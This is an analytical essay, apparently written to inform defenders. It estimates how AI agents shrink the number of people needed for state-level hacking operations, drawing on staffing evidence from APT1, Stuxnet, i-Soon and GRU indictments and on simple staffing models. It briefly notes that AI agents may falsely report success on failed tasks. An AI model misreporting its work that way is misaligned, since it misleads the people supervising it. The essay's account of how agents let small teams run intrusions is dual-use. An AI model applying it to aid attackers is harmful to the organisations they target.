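# How AI changes the minimum team size needed for sophisticated operations

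## What is a minimum team size, and why do sophisticated operations need teams?

The minimum team size of an operation is the smallest number of people who could carry it out to a given standard in a given time. Governments and companies that prepare for hackers, terrorists and other hostile groups have long assumed that the most capable groups are large organisations, which are few and hard to hide. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt, because AI systems can now do some of the work that such groups used to recruit people to do. If the minimum falls far enough, a handful of people could attempt operations that once required an intelligence agency. The best evidence comes from hacking, because most of the work happens on computers, where an AI system can do it directly.

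An operation is a planned course of hostile action towards one goal, such as copying a weapons maker's designs. A sophisticated operation has many linked steps and requires several kinds of expertise and sustained work. The usual example is long-term espionage inside a defended network. Advanced persistent threats (APTs) are skilled, usually state-backed hacking groups that specialise in this kind of espionage and pursue chosen targets over months or years. NIST, the US standards agency, also defines APTs as adapting to the defender's resistance and keeping up the level of activity their goals require.

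Victims of hacking use the word "sophisticated" much more freely. The British telecoms company TalkTalk applied it to a breach in 2015. Police investigating the company's breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old that year. The Belfer Center paper *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* contrasts that case with Equation, a group that was probably part of the US National Security Agency and whose code could survive a complete wipe of the hard drive. Success is a poor test of sophistication, since TalkTalk's intruders succeeded. Better tests include the quality of a group's tools, its speed, how often it makes basic mistakes and the ambition of its goal. Secrecy is another, and it bears directly on team size. A group that wants its other operations to survive the discovery of one must use separate tools and procedures for each. The Belfer Center paper, which predates today's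 AI, says an individual or small group probably couldn't afford this.

### Fixing the target, the standard and the deadline

The minimum team size for an operation depends on what the team has to do, how well and by when. Max Smeets, who studies state hacking at ETH Zurich, illustrated this in the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. A thief with a hammer can take a handbag from a parked car on a dark, quiet street without any help. Taking one from a particular car at 2 pm, while the car is moving, is harder because the thief has to find the car, get close to it and be sure of succeeding at the first attempt. Smeets thinks hacking works the same way. One course is enough training for an untargeted attack with no fixed effect or timing, but achieving a specific effect at a specific moment is often hard even for states.

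A shorter deadline raises the minimum team size. Suppose an operation takes 10,000 hours of work and each member can give it 40 hours a week. Over six months each person can work 1,040 hours, so the operation needs at least ten people. Over two years, three could do it. A lower standard also reduces the work required, since a group that does not mind being discovered can skip much of the testing and concealment.

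A fair count also has to state what the team starts with. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, points out that state groups reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than the capability did. A team of five may therefore be relying on the past work of hundreds. An organisation's payroll, on the other hand, can overstate the minimum, because it may cover many operations at once and include staff a criminal group would do without, such as lawyers and press officers. Smeets warns that a figure like 50 or 500 hackers reveals little unless one knows what they can do.

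### The stages of a long intrusion

Intrusions differ in detail but follow a similar sequence. In IBM's framework for defenders, the attacker first chooses an objective and studies the target from outside. The attacker then breaks in, expands that access by moving through the network and securing a lasting presence, and finally meets the objective. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) has the fullest list of the people involved, based on the staff of a military hacking force.

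Someone must first choose the targets. In a state force, strategists decide what the operation should achieve, and specialists called targeteers nominate the systems to attack and assess the collateral damage. They rely on maps of other people's networks, and the most mature groups spend heavily on these maps. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, for example, keeps a database of computers that network engineers and system administrators use, because those people have access to many other systems.

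Breaking into a system takes people to prepare the tools as well as people to carry out the intrusion. Vulnerability analysts look for flaws in software, developers build tools that exploit them, and testers check that the tools will work on the target's systems. Support staff register accounts and buy what the group does not make itself. Smeets thinks people overrate zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Known flaws often work as well because fixes arrive slowly. By his figures, makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days to issue one. The Russian group Sandworm used a known flaw when it cut power in Ukraine in December 2016. In such cases a group needs close knowledge of the target, which takes people and time to acquire.

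Once inside a network, the operators (the people at the keyboard) have to gain wider permissions, learn how the network is laid out and reach the systems they are targeting. This can take a long time. GCHQ's intrusion into the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom went deeper in stages through 2010 and 2011. Each further action gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists among the attacker's disadvantages.

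To take the data, the group needs servers it controls, which it uses to track the machines it has broken into, update its tools and carry files out. System administrators keep these systems running. Attackers do some of the work slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

Once files are stolen, technical analysts process them, and linguists and country specialists work out what they mean. Criminal groups long lacked such people. Smeets describes gangs that stole gigabytes from a company and could not tell what they had, especially when they did not speak its language. If the goal is damage, the group may also need engineers. Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, required a working copy of the plant for tests and nuclear scientists to check its accuracy.

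### Why one person was not enough

The most obvious reason for having a team is the range of skills an operation needs. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that no human is an expert in all the fields of cybersecurity, and lists reverse engineering, network architecture, compiler design, anomaly detection and web interfaces as related but distinct fields. *A systematic literature review of cyberwarfare and state-sponsored hacking teams* (2022) cites research in which thirty professions predominate in building a national cyber army. That figure covers defence as well as attack, so it overstates what a single intrusion needs.

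Even a person with every necessary skill would not have enough time to do all the work alone. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses estimates from ten offensive security experts at Google of how many days a median-skilled colleague without AI would need to replicate major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet. The study treats any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck. This threshold is useful for thinking about team size because a tool that eliminates a phase worth 2% of the labour barely reduces the number of people needed.

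Some operations also need teams because they require constant attention. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes five people working 40-hour weeks. Lohn notes that AI's ability to work day and night is a clearer advantage over individuals than over teams, which can already alternate shifts.

Other tasks need someone who is in a particular place or whom somebody trusts. In the Stuxnet operation, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected intelligence about the centrifuges, and the attackers used it to update and install the program. Bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate inside the target organisation have also traditionally depended on human contact.

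These reasons combine in a simple way. Let S be the fewest people whose skills together cover every role, W the total hours of work, H the hours each person can give before the deadline, C the number needed to staff the essential posts at all hours, and P the number who must be in different places or relationships at the same time. The minimum team size N then obeys:

N ≥ max(S, W/H, C, P)

The requirement that needs the most people sets the minimum team size. If the skills call for four people, the cover for five and the volume of work for ten, the operation needs at least ten, and an AI system that supplied missing skills without saving any hours would leave it at ten. Real teams are often larger than the minimum because people have to coordinate. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the ease of attack depends on how skilfully an organisation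 manages complex technology. A smaller team might have less of this managing to do.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report turned these ingredients into a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level covers operations up to roughly the capability its definition describes, and defenders use the definitions to decide what to protect against. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them.

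| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Many hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Many individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
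| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many leading state-backed groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
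| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher at the target, who have far fewer resources but already have access. The most cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

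The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and RAND treats their titles as examples only. Each level is defined as "comparable to" a team of a certain size, so the scale rates what an operation can achieve, and three people whose AI tools let them match the hundred would count as OC4. Before AI, real headcount matched the comparable team size fairly well, since people, skill, time and money tended to rise together, though not evenly. Between OC4 and OC5, the number of people grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, and the longer duration can explain only part of that difference. At the top of the scale, labour is a smaller share of the resources an attacker needs.

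### Two hypotheses about AI

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other means available to them. It depends greatly on the kind of AI. A chatbot only answers, so its user has to carry out each step, while an AI agent is a model that is given a goal and tools and carries out many steps itself. In the experiments behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 found the harder hacking exercises very difficult, whereas users without expertise can now solve them all with agents.

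One hypothesis is that AI lowers the skill each team member needs, so that novices become capable. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues for this. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and whatever they could actually do depended on their own skill. "Script kiddies", who ran tools written by others, already had some ability without the skill, and the essay argues that AI is quickly widening that gap. It adds that doctors and engineers seldom use their knowledge to murder people because their long training also teaches a code of ethics, which people who get the ability from a tool never acquire. This argument applies less well to hacking than to medicine, because Smeets observes that some of the best hackers taught themselves as children, for fun, and no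 profession vetted them either.

The other hypothesis is that AI lowers the hours of labour an operation needs (W in the formula above), so that a few experts replace a large staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes skilled human operators as the bottleneck in most stages of an attack, and AI as a substitute for their labour. The experts still choose the target and judge the results, while AI agents do the searching, coding and reading that junior colleagues used to do.

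*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists "skill democratization" and "scale and velocity amplification" as separate mechanisms, but they overlap. An expert in one field who uses AI to cover four others gains skills and no longer needs four colleagues. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) groups these effects under "attack compression", meaning any reduction in the attacker's time, skill, cost or coordination effort. The term is useful to a defender who wants to know whether attacks are getting easier, but it doesn't show which attackers benefit.

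*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and separately estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the added risk, and AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. The inputs were the judgements of human experts and of language models playing experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Separating attackers from attempts also complicates the labour hypothesis, because a group that saves half its hours can either shed half its people or keep them all and attack twice as often.

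The two hypotheses predict different new attackers. If AI mainly supplies skill, they will be numerous and inexperienced, people at OC1 who begin to manage what used to take OC2 or OC3. If it mainly supplies labour, they will come from the much smaller group who already know the work, such as a criminal crew of ten or a few former government hackers who can run something close to an OC4 operation, though without the legal cover and human agents that a state provides. A beginner's first break-in at a well-defended company would support the skill hypothesis, while a veteran producing what used to take a department would support the labour hypothesis. An experiment that recruits only beginners would miss the second kind of evidence.

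## How many people did state hacking operations take before AI?

RAND's scale defines the most capable hacking operations by comparing them to teams of 100 or 1,000 people, but these numbers don't measure the staffing of real operations, which governments keep secret. Outsiders have estimated that staffing from office buildings, servers, computer code, leaked company files and criminal charges. Their estimates range from fewer than ten people to more than 100,000, largely because they counted different things.

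People often confuse four headcounts. The organisation is the whole agency or military department. The unit is the part of it with a particular hacking mission, including managers, accountants and building staff. The operation team is everyone whose work goes into one operation, such as developers, testers and translators as well as hackers. The operators are the people at the keyboard inside the target's network. Some figures are broader than any of these. For example, RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

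Of the four, the operation team is closest in size to the minimum, but it is the hardest to observe from outside. Even an exact count would show how many people a state chose to use, which may be more than it needed. An agency with staff to spare might put twenty people on a job that eight could do.

### The dispute over APT1

*APT1*, a 2013 report by the US security company Mandiant, describes a Chinese group that had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006. Mandiant traced the group to Shanghai and concluded that it was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit belonged to a department with an estimated 130,000 staff, according to a contractor's report to a US congressional commission. That department also intercepted communications and trained linguists, so its size is a poor guide to the size of the hacking group.

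Mandiant estimated from the unit's buildings that the unit itself had hundreds of staff, and perhaps thousands. Its central building in Shanghai had 12 storeys and 130,663 square feet, which the company thought was enough for about 2,000 people. The unit also had several other buildings, some larger, as well as a clinic and a kindergarten.

This method estimates how many people the building could hold. Two thousand people would have about 65 square feet each, including corridors and stairs. At 150 square feet each, it would hold about 870. Nobody outside knew how full the building was or how many of its occupants worked on hacking. The estimate also assumes that APT1 and Unit 61398 were the same group, and the evidence for that was strong but indirect.

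Mandiant inferred from the size of the group's infrastructure that it had at least dozens of operators, and potentially hundreds. It had confirmed 937 of the group's control servers in two years and estimated that more than 1,000 were in use. Intruders ran these servers by hand, logging in to them and sometimes editing files to pass commands to the infected machines. Mandiant added that the operators would need direct support from linguists, malware authors, researchers, and industry experts who could turn a client's request into instructions, along with staff for computer equipment, finance and logistics.

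The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, replied that 20 to 30 people could have set up and run everything Mandiant had documented. It accepted that an organised unit was working from Shanghai, probably with government approval, but considered the infrastructure modest. APT1's servers used fewer than 1,000 internet addresses, while Syracuse University had more than 120,000. Large botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one controller) contain tens of thousands or even millions of machines.

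Comparing numbers of machines is a poor way to estimate labour, because a botnet's controller can send one command to every machine at once, whereas APT1's intruders dealt with many of their servers individually. The Internet Governance Project also didn't explain how it arrived at its figure of 20 to 30.

Mandiant's own figures allow a rough check. The group broke into 141 victims in seven years, or about 20 a year, and kept its access for an average of 356 days, so it would have had about 20 intrusions open at a typical moment. It did not work on each of them every day. In one case, an intruder came back once a week for four weeks to collect the latest emails. A staff of 20 to 30 would give each open intrusion at least one person, which seems workable. However, the load was uneven, with at least 17 new victims in January 2011 alone, and the 356-day average covers only the 91 victims for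 which Mandiant knew the end date.

Mandiant also believed it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity. If it saw a tenth, the group had about 200 intrusions open at once and, with the same staffing per intrusion, would have needed 200 to 300 people. The two estimates are compatible because one covers a unit's whole staff and the other covers only the people needed for its documented work.

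Researchers also disagree about what happened to the stolen files. APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months, which would be useful only if someone sorted through it. Mandiant thought the thefts served China's industrial planning. Such an operation would take a large staff to choose targets and pass on the results. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the victims covered only four of the seven strategic industries in China's five-year plan. It thought the hackers had broken in wherever they could and taken whatever they found. A group that works like that needs far fewer analysts, though it gets less from what it steals.

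### Estimates of the Stuxnet team

Stuxnet, the program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, has attracted more estimates of team size than any other state hacking operation. Symantec, a US security company, put the core team at five to ten people in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). Schneier reported estimates of eight to ten in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (2010). Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, thought a team of ten would have needed at least two or three years (Kushner, *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, 2013). Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems, counted at least six specialists for one portion of the code.

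| Estimate | People | Time | Labour implied | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 5 to 10 | Six months | 2.5 to 5 person-years | Core development |
| Schneier | 8 to 10 | Six months | 4 to 5 person-years | Writing the program |
| Schouwenberg, in Kushner | 10 | At least two or three years | At least 20 to 30 person-years | Creating the program |
| Langner | At least 6 | Not stated | Not stated | Control-system code only |

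The estimates agree fairly well on the number of people but differ by a factor of up to twelve on the labour, from two and a half to 30 person-years. All of them are based on study of the finished code, which does not record the hours spent writing it. The difference matters because a 30 person-year job has much more work for AI to automate.

Langner's count shows how much such figures depend on assumptions. He divided the control-system code into three parts. One let the attackers run their own instructions on Siemens controllers, and the other two attacked different equipment in the plant. The two attack parts differed enough in structure to suggest different authors. He assumed two people worked on each of the three parts, reasoning that anyone inventing an unprecedented attack would want a colleague to challenge the plan. The attackers switched from one attack to the other in 2009, but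 Langner had at first believed both ran at the same time, as he explained in his later and fuller analysis, *To Kill a Centrifuge*. His six specialists may therefore never have formed a single team.

None of these figures covers the whole operation. Symantec's excludes management, quality assurance, the people who built test systems and those who maintained the control server. Langner judged that the working copy of the plant, which had to run on real uranium hexafluoride, was beyond the means of criminals and terrorists. He thought that gathering the intelligence and getting the program into the site also took a state's resources.

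The programmers also had help from earlier work. Researchers at Kaspersky and Symantec concluded that Stuxnet came from a common software platform designed to produce many cyberweapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet cyberweapon looks to be one on a production line, researchers say*. Estimates of Stuxnet's core team don't include the people who built that platform.

However, Langner estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, since the aim was to make the damage look like unreliable equipment. Other attackers might not try as hard to stay hidden.

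### What the i-Soon leak showed

Leaked company files are better evidence than the size of a building, because they show how an organisation divided its work. In February 2024 someone posted more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, analysed them in *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024). According to a presentation among the files, the company's hacking teams had more than 70 people. Three "penetration teams" broke into targets, a support team handled technical problems, and a research team probably studied targets in advance.

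The figure of 70 is uncertain because it comes from sales material, and a company selling its services has a reason to look large. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* (2024), by the French security company HarfangLab, gives roughly 70 as the workforce of the entire firm, including sales staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) of i-Soon personnel puts the workforce at over 100 at certain times. Staff numbers may have changed over the years, and the sources may also have confused the unit with the whole firm. HarfangLab considered the leaked files authentic but could not rule out that whoever leaked them had removed or altered some.

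On any of these figures, the team for one operation was much smaller than the company. According to the BfV, i-Soon received a target from a client, put together a team to suit it, chose or built the tools, collected the data and supported the client afterwards. i-Soon could run several such campaigns at once. If the 70 people were spread evenly over the five teams, each team would have had 14 members. The leak doesn't show the actual split, and a campaign might have drawn on people from several teams.

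The roles overlapped too. Prosecutors described the head of the infrastructure support team as carrying out some of the hacks herself, and another employee as both hacking and acquiring infrastructure. In May 2018, after leaving the company, that employee sent deceptive emails to about 63 accounts at the US Department of Commerce and one of its agencies. The indictment names nobody else in that attempt, so one person could evidently manage this kind of operation. The attempt failed, as had one in 2017 on more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, when he was working with colleagues that included i-Soon's chief executive.

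i-Soon's payroll also leaves out people it depended on. HarfangLab found no sign that the company could develop its own exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and it seems to have bought some of its malware from partners. Staff discussed flaws that entrants in a Chinese hacking competition had discovered, which a ministry passed on to selected provinces. They decided to wait until somebody else had turned these into reliable tools. The company was also short of qualified staff, and its workers complained of low pay.

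HarfangLab judged that i-Soon's main difficulty was processing the data it stole. The company developed software that used deep learning, a form of AI, to sort emails and work out who knew whom. The pre-chatbot baseline therefore already included some automation, in work where the company had more data than its analysts could read.

### Counting indicted Russian officers

US indictments of officers in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, give their names and sometimes their jobs. In July 2018 prosecutors charged twelve officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party and the 2016 US election. Nine belonged to one unit and three to another. The twelve included commanders, officers who wrote deceptive emails, officers who developed and monitored malware, and one who supervised computer infrastructure.

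In October 2018 prosecutors charged seven GRU officers, three of whom they had charged before, mainly over attacks on anti-doping bodies. Four of the seven had travelled to The Hague that April to get within range of the international chemical weapons watchdog's wireless network. So some GRU operations needed people near the target as well as hackers in Moscow.

A third indictment, in October 2020, named six officers of the unit known as Sandworm. It covered several years of operations, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 release of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Prosecutors said four of the six had developed parts of NotPetya. One of the six was also named in the July 2018 indictment, so the three indictments together name 21 different officers.

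That number is a minimum, because prosecutors charge only the people they can identify and believe they can prove a case against. A translator or a technician who maintains servers may never come to their attention. In the i-Soon case, for example, prosecutors charged eight employees of a company that at times had over 100. The number of defendants can also overstate the size of the team behind a single break-in. Some of the twelve Russian officers were commanders with other duties, and the charges covered several separate break-ins as well as the publication of the stolen documents. None of the officers has stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

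### What small groups did without AI

Three Americans aged about 20 wrote Mirai in 2016. It took over home cameras, routers and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. At its peak it controlled hundreds of thousands of devices and produced some of the largest attacks of this kind recorded until then. Three people thus controlled several hundred times as many machines as APT1 had servers, which supports the Internet Governance Project's point that a thousand servers need not mean a large staff.

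Mirai's three authors caused only part of the damage associated with its name, because one of them published the code and other people built their own versions. In October 2016 attackers used one of these versions to make Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for much of a day for many Americans. Flooding a website is also one of the easiest kinds of attack, since the attacker does not have to enter the target's network or stay hidden there. The state's contractors needed few people for it too. Prosecutors said a single i-Soon employee started the flood that temporarily shut down a newspaper's website in December 2016.

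LAPSUS$, a loose group made up largely of teenagers, came closer to what state groups do because it got inside well-defended companies. It stole data from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and others in 2021 and 2022. RAND uses the theft of Microsoft's source code as an example of a severe breach at an organisation that had invested heavily in security. The group relied mostly on buying stolen passwords, talking help desks into granting access, taking over phone numbers and offering to pay employees for a way in. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part. One of them had broken into the games company Rockstar from a hotel room while on police bail.

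These cases show that a small group could break into a major company before AI, but such groups lacked nearly all the capabilities that long-term espionage requires after an intrusion. APT1 stayed inside its victims' networks for almost a year on average and worked on dozens of organisations at a time. LAPSUS$ announced its thefts online, and the police made arrests within months. LAPSUS$ also took what it could reach, whereas i-Soon's clients could name the person whose emails they wanted. Nothing in the public record suggests that LAPSUS$ had the staff to analyse large amounts of stolen data for a government.

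Part of this contrast may come from motive. The members of LAPSUS$ seem to have wanted money and notoriety, which gave them little reason to read a ministry's emails quietly for a year. Smeets's *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* notes that experts disagreed about what groups without a state could achieve if they tried. Langner thought they could do more than most people assumed. He thought they could not repeat a Stuxnet-style attack on a secret nuclear plant, but power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment, so knowledge of one site applies to others. He believed attackers could hit many such sites crudely without a state's resources, and he admitted that he did not know why nobody had.

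Small groups probably could not use some other methods, whatever their motives. RAND worked with experts to examine 38 ways to steal an AI model's files, and eight were probably feasible for states but not for any group up to the level of ten experienced professionals. Some skills were also extremely rare. Flame, a spying program related to Stuxnet, could get onto a computer by posing as a Windows update. Schouwenberg told Kushner that perhaps only ten programmers in the world could have engineered this, and another researcher thought it had required a supercomputer and many scientists.

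### The baseline

Public evidence suggests that five to thirty people often worked directly on one state operation, inside organisations of hundreds or thousands. This rough range leaves out most of the testing and intelligence work behind Stuxnet, and it comes only from discovered operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and those may have used larger teams.

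Even so, the size of the baseline affects how many fewer people we should expect an operation to need with AI. If AI halved the labour in an i-Soon campaign that had 14 people, the campaign would need seven fewer. Applying the same percentage to the whole company would suggest a saving of more than fifty people, most of whom would have had no part in the campaign.

State hacking operations took few people, yet independent groups of ten were not already matching them. Headcount can't have been the main obstacle, since criminal gangs of that size were common. The likelier obstacles were finding the right ten people and getting the support that state hackers had, such as tested tools, intelligence about the target, agents on site and protection from arrest. AI would have to provide some of these, or make them unnecessary, before a small group could match a state. Saving time matters most where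 staff hours were already the limit, which at i-Soon was in reading what the hackers had stolen.

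## Which jobs can AI take over, and which still need people?

AI makes a team smaller only if it saves more hours than people spend instructing it and checking its work. Those hours also have to be saved in the right jobs, because an operation that needs someone inside a locked building still needs that person even if the rest of the work takes no time. The new minimum team size depends on how many hours of work remain for people and which jobs need a person however few hours they take.

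### A simple staffing model

The volume of work requires this many people:

people needed = (hours left to humans + hours spent supervising AI) / (hours one person can work before the deadline)

The answer still can't fall below the floors set by skills, round-the-clock posts and jobs in different places.

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose an operation takes 20,000 hours of work and has to finish in 26 weeks. One person working 40 hours a week contributes 1,040 hours, so the operation needs about 19 people. If AI does 85% of the work, or 17,000 hours, and supervising it takes 5% of that time, people are left with 3,000 hours of their own work and 850 hours of supervision. That requires about four people.

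| Made-up scenario | Hours left to humans | Hours of supervision | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20,000 | 0 | 19.2 |
| AI does 85%, supervision costs 5% | 3,000 | 850 | 3.7 |
| AI does 85%, supervision costs 20% | 3,000 | 3,400 | 6.2 |
| AI does 85%, supervision costs 50% | 3,000 | 8,500 | 11.1 |
| AI does 90%, supervision costs 5% | 2,000 | 900 | 2.8 |
| AI does 90%, supervision costs nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 1.9 |

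Team size depends heavily on how much time people spend supervising the AI. If checking takes 20% of the automated hours instead of 5%, the team grows from four people to six, and at 50% it grows to 11. Raising AI's share of the work from 85% to 90% reduces the team by only one person.

If people have to do 10% of the work because AI can't, this operation needs at least two people, however good the AI is at the rest. In an operation on the scale of RAND's OC4, that 10% would occupy ten people, as many as a whole OC3 team, and on the scale of OC5 it would occupy 100. Ten people could manage an OC5-scale operation only if AI did 99% of the work without supervision.

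Percentages of automated work are easy to misread because the share of steps automated can differ from the share of hours saved. If AI carries out 85% of the steps in a 20,000-hour operation, but the remaining steps take up 40% of the hours, people still have 8,000 hours of work. The team then needs about eight members, not counting supervision. The same caution applies to published estimates of how much of a real attack AI carried out.

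The minimum skills a team needs are harder to calculate than the hours of work. AI can replace an expert only where the team can use the AI's work without an expert to check it. Hackers who don't read Persian can use a machine translation, because they will usually notice if it makes no sense. But if they know nothing about centrifuges, they still need an engineer to judge whether a plan for damaging one would work, even if the engineer has only a few days of work.

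### Savings from coordination

A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, so pairs grow much faster than headcount. Nineteen people form 171 pairs, and four people form six.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that every pair of team members needs half an hour of conversation a week. Each member of the team of 19 would spend nine hours a week talking and have 31 left for the operation, so the team would miss its deadline. Hiring more people would only partly help, because each newcomer has to talk to everyone else. To finish the 20,000 hours of work on time, the team would need about 31 people, each spending 15 hours a week talking. With AI, each member of a team of four would spend only an hour and a half a week talking, and the team would still finish on time. On these assumptions, AI reduces the team from 31 people to four, compared with 19 to four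 in the simpler calculation.

This exaggerates the saving, because organisations avoid most of these conversations. If twenty people work in four groups of five and only the leaders talk across groups, 46 pairs of people need to talk instead of 190. Intelligence agencies have another reason to limit these conversations, since people can't reveal what they don't know.

AI agents that share a job also have to coordinate. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system called HPTSA that assigns specialised agents to different classes of website flaw. In tests on zero-days, it succeeded within five attempts in 42% of cases and performed up to 4.3 times as well as earlier single-agent systems. Another system, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight agents across a network of about 8,000 computers. Dividing work between specialists evidently helps AI systems too, but software handles their communication,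 so it takes little staff time.

### Why experts might gain most from AI agents

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano developed a theory of how organisations use scarce expertise. Less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the exceptions to someone who knows more, so experts don't spend time on problems a junior colleague could solve. The number of workers one expert can support depends on how often those workers need help and how long it takes to help them.

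Suppose each worker faces 100 problems a week, gets stuck on five and needs half an hour of help with each of those. An expert who spends 40 hours a week helping can support 16 workers. If the workers get stuck twice as often, the expert can support only eight.

The same reasoning explains how much time it takes to supervise AI agents. If the agents hand back one task in ten, and resolving it takes an expert half as long as doing the whole task would have, supervision takes 5% of the hours the work would have taken without AI. This assumes that the agents can detect when they are stuck. If they sometimes report success on tasks they have failed, the expert also has to check the finished work, which takes more time.

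*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to Garicano's theory. In its model, who benefits depends on whether the AI can work on its own. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, because it does routine work and gives them more "workers" to direct. AI that can only give advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, who get stuck less often and depend less on human experts.

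This suggests that both hypotheses about AI and hostile groups could be right about different tools. Chatbots would mostly help novices, and agents would mostly let experts work without staff. The evidence for this is indirect, since the model measures benefit as income in a labour market. A criminal can't recruit as freely as a company, so AI agents that replace junior staff might be worth even more to a skilled criminal than to a skilled manager.

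These models rank everyone's knowledge on a single scale, so an expert knows everything that a less knowledgeable worker knows. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead assumes that people and AI systems each know things the other doesn't, and that together they can solve problems neither could solve alone. Computing power is plentiful in this model, so human time limits how many such partnerships can form. This model describes a small hacking team better, because its members will often direct AI in fields they don't know well. The team gains abilities that none of its members has, but it is less likely to catch the AI's mistakes in those fields.

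### Team size in lawful work

Companies can compare the same job with and without AI, which is rarely possible for secret operations. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes such an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, where 776 professionals developed ideas for new products in a one-day workshop. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. Half of each group had an AI chatbot.

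The researchers measured quality in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores vary. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with a chatbot therefore did at least as well as two people without one. When AI was available, a second person added almost nothing on average, but pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best ideas.

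AI also made up for missing expertise. Technical staff working without it tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among those who used AI. This is direct evidence that AI can lower the skill floor, at least from two people to one. However, the participants only had to propose products, not make or sell them, and had little to coordinate in one day, whereas a long intrusion consists mostly of carrying out a plan.

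Two record-breaking calculations in September 2026 are better evidence about carrying out technical work. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor a published list of such numbers. A team of six had set the previous record in February 2020, with an 829-bit number. That took several months and thousands of computers, according to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

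On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored a number of about 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. With these agents, Lu alone did a larger job than the six specialists who set the previous record in 2020. One of the six told Hall that he expected Lu's number to take about three times as much computing as theirs.

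As with Stuxnet, a count of one leaves out a good deal of help. Other people had written the software that the agents adapted, and both engineers worked for AI companies and used idle machines. The calculation was also unusually easy to supervise. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes, so the engineers didn't have to take the agents' result on trust. Hackers in someone else's network have no such test and may learn of a mistake only when the defenders shut them out.

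### Where the saved hours go

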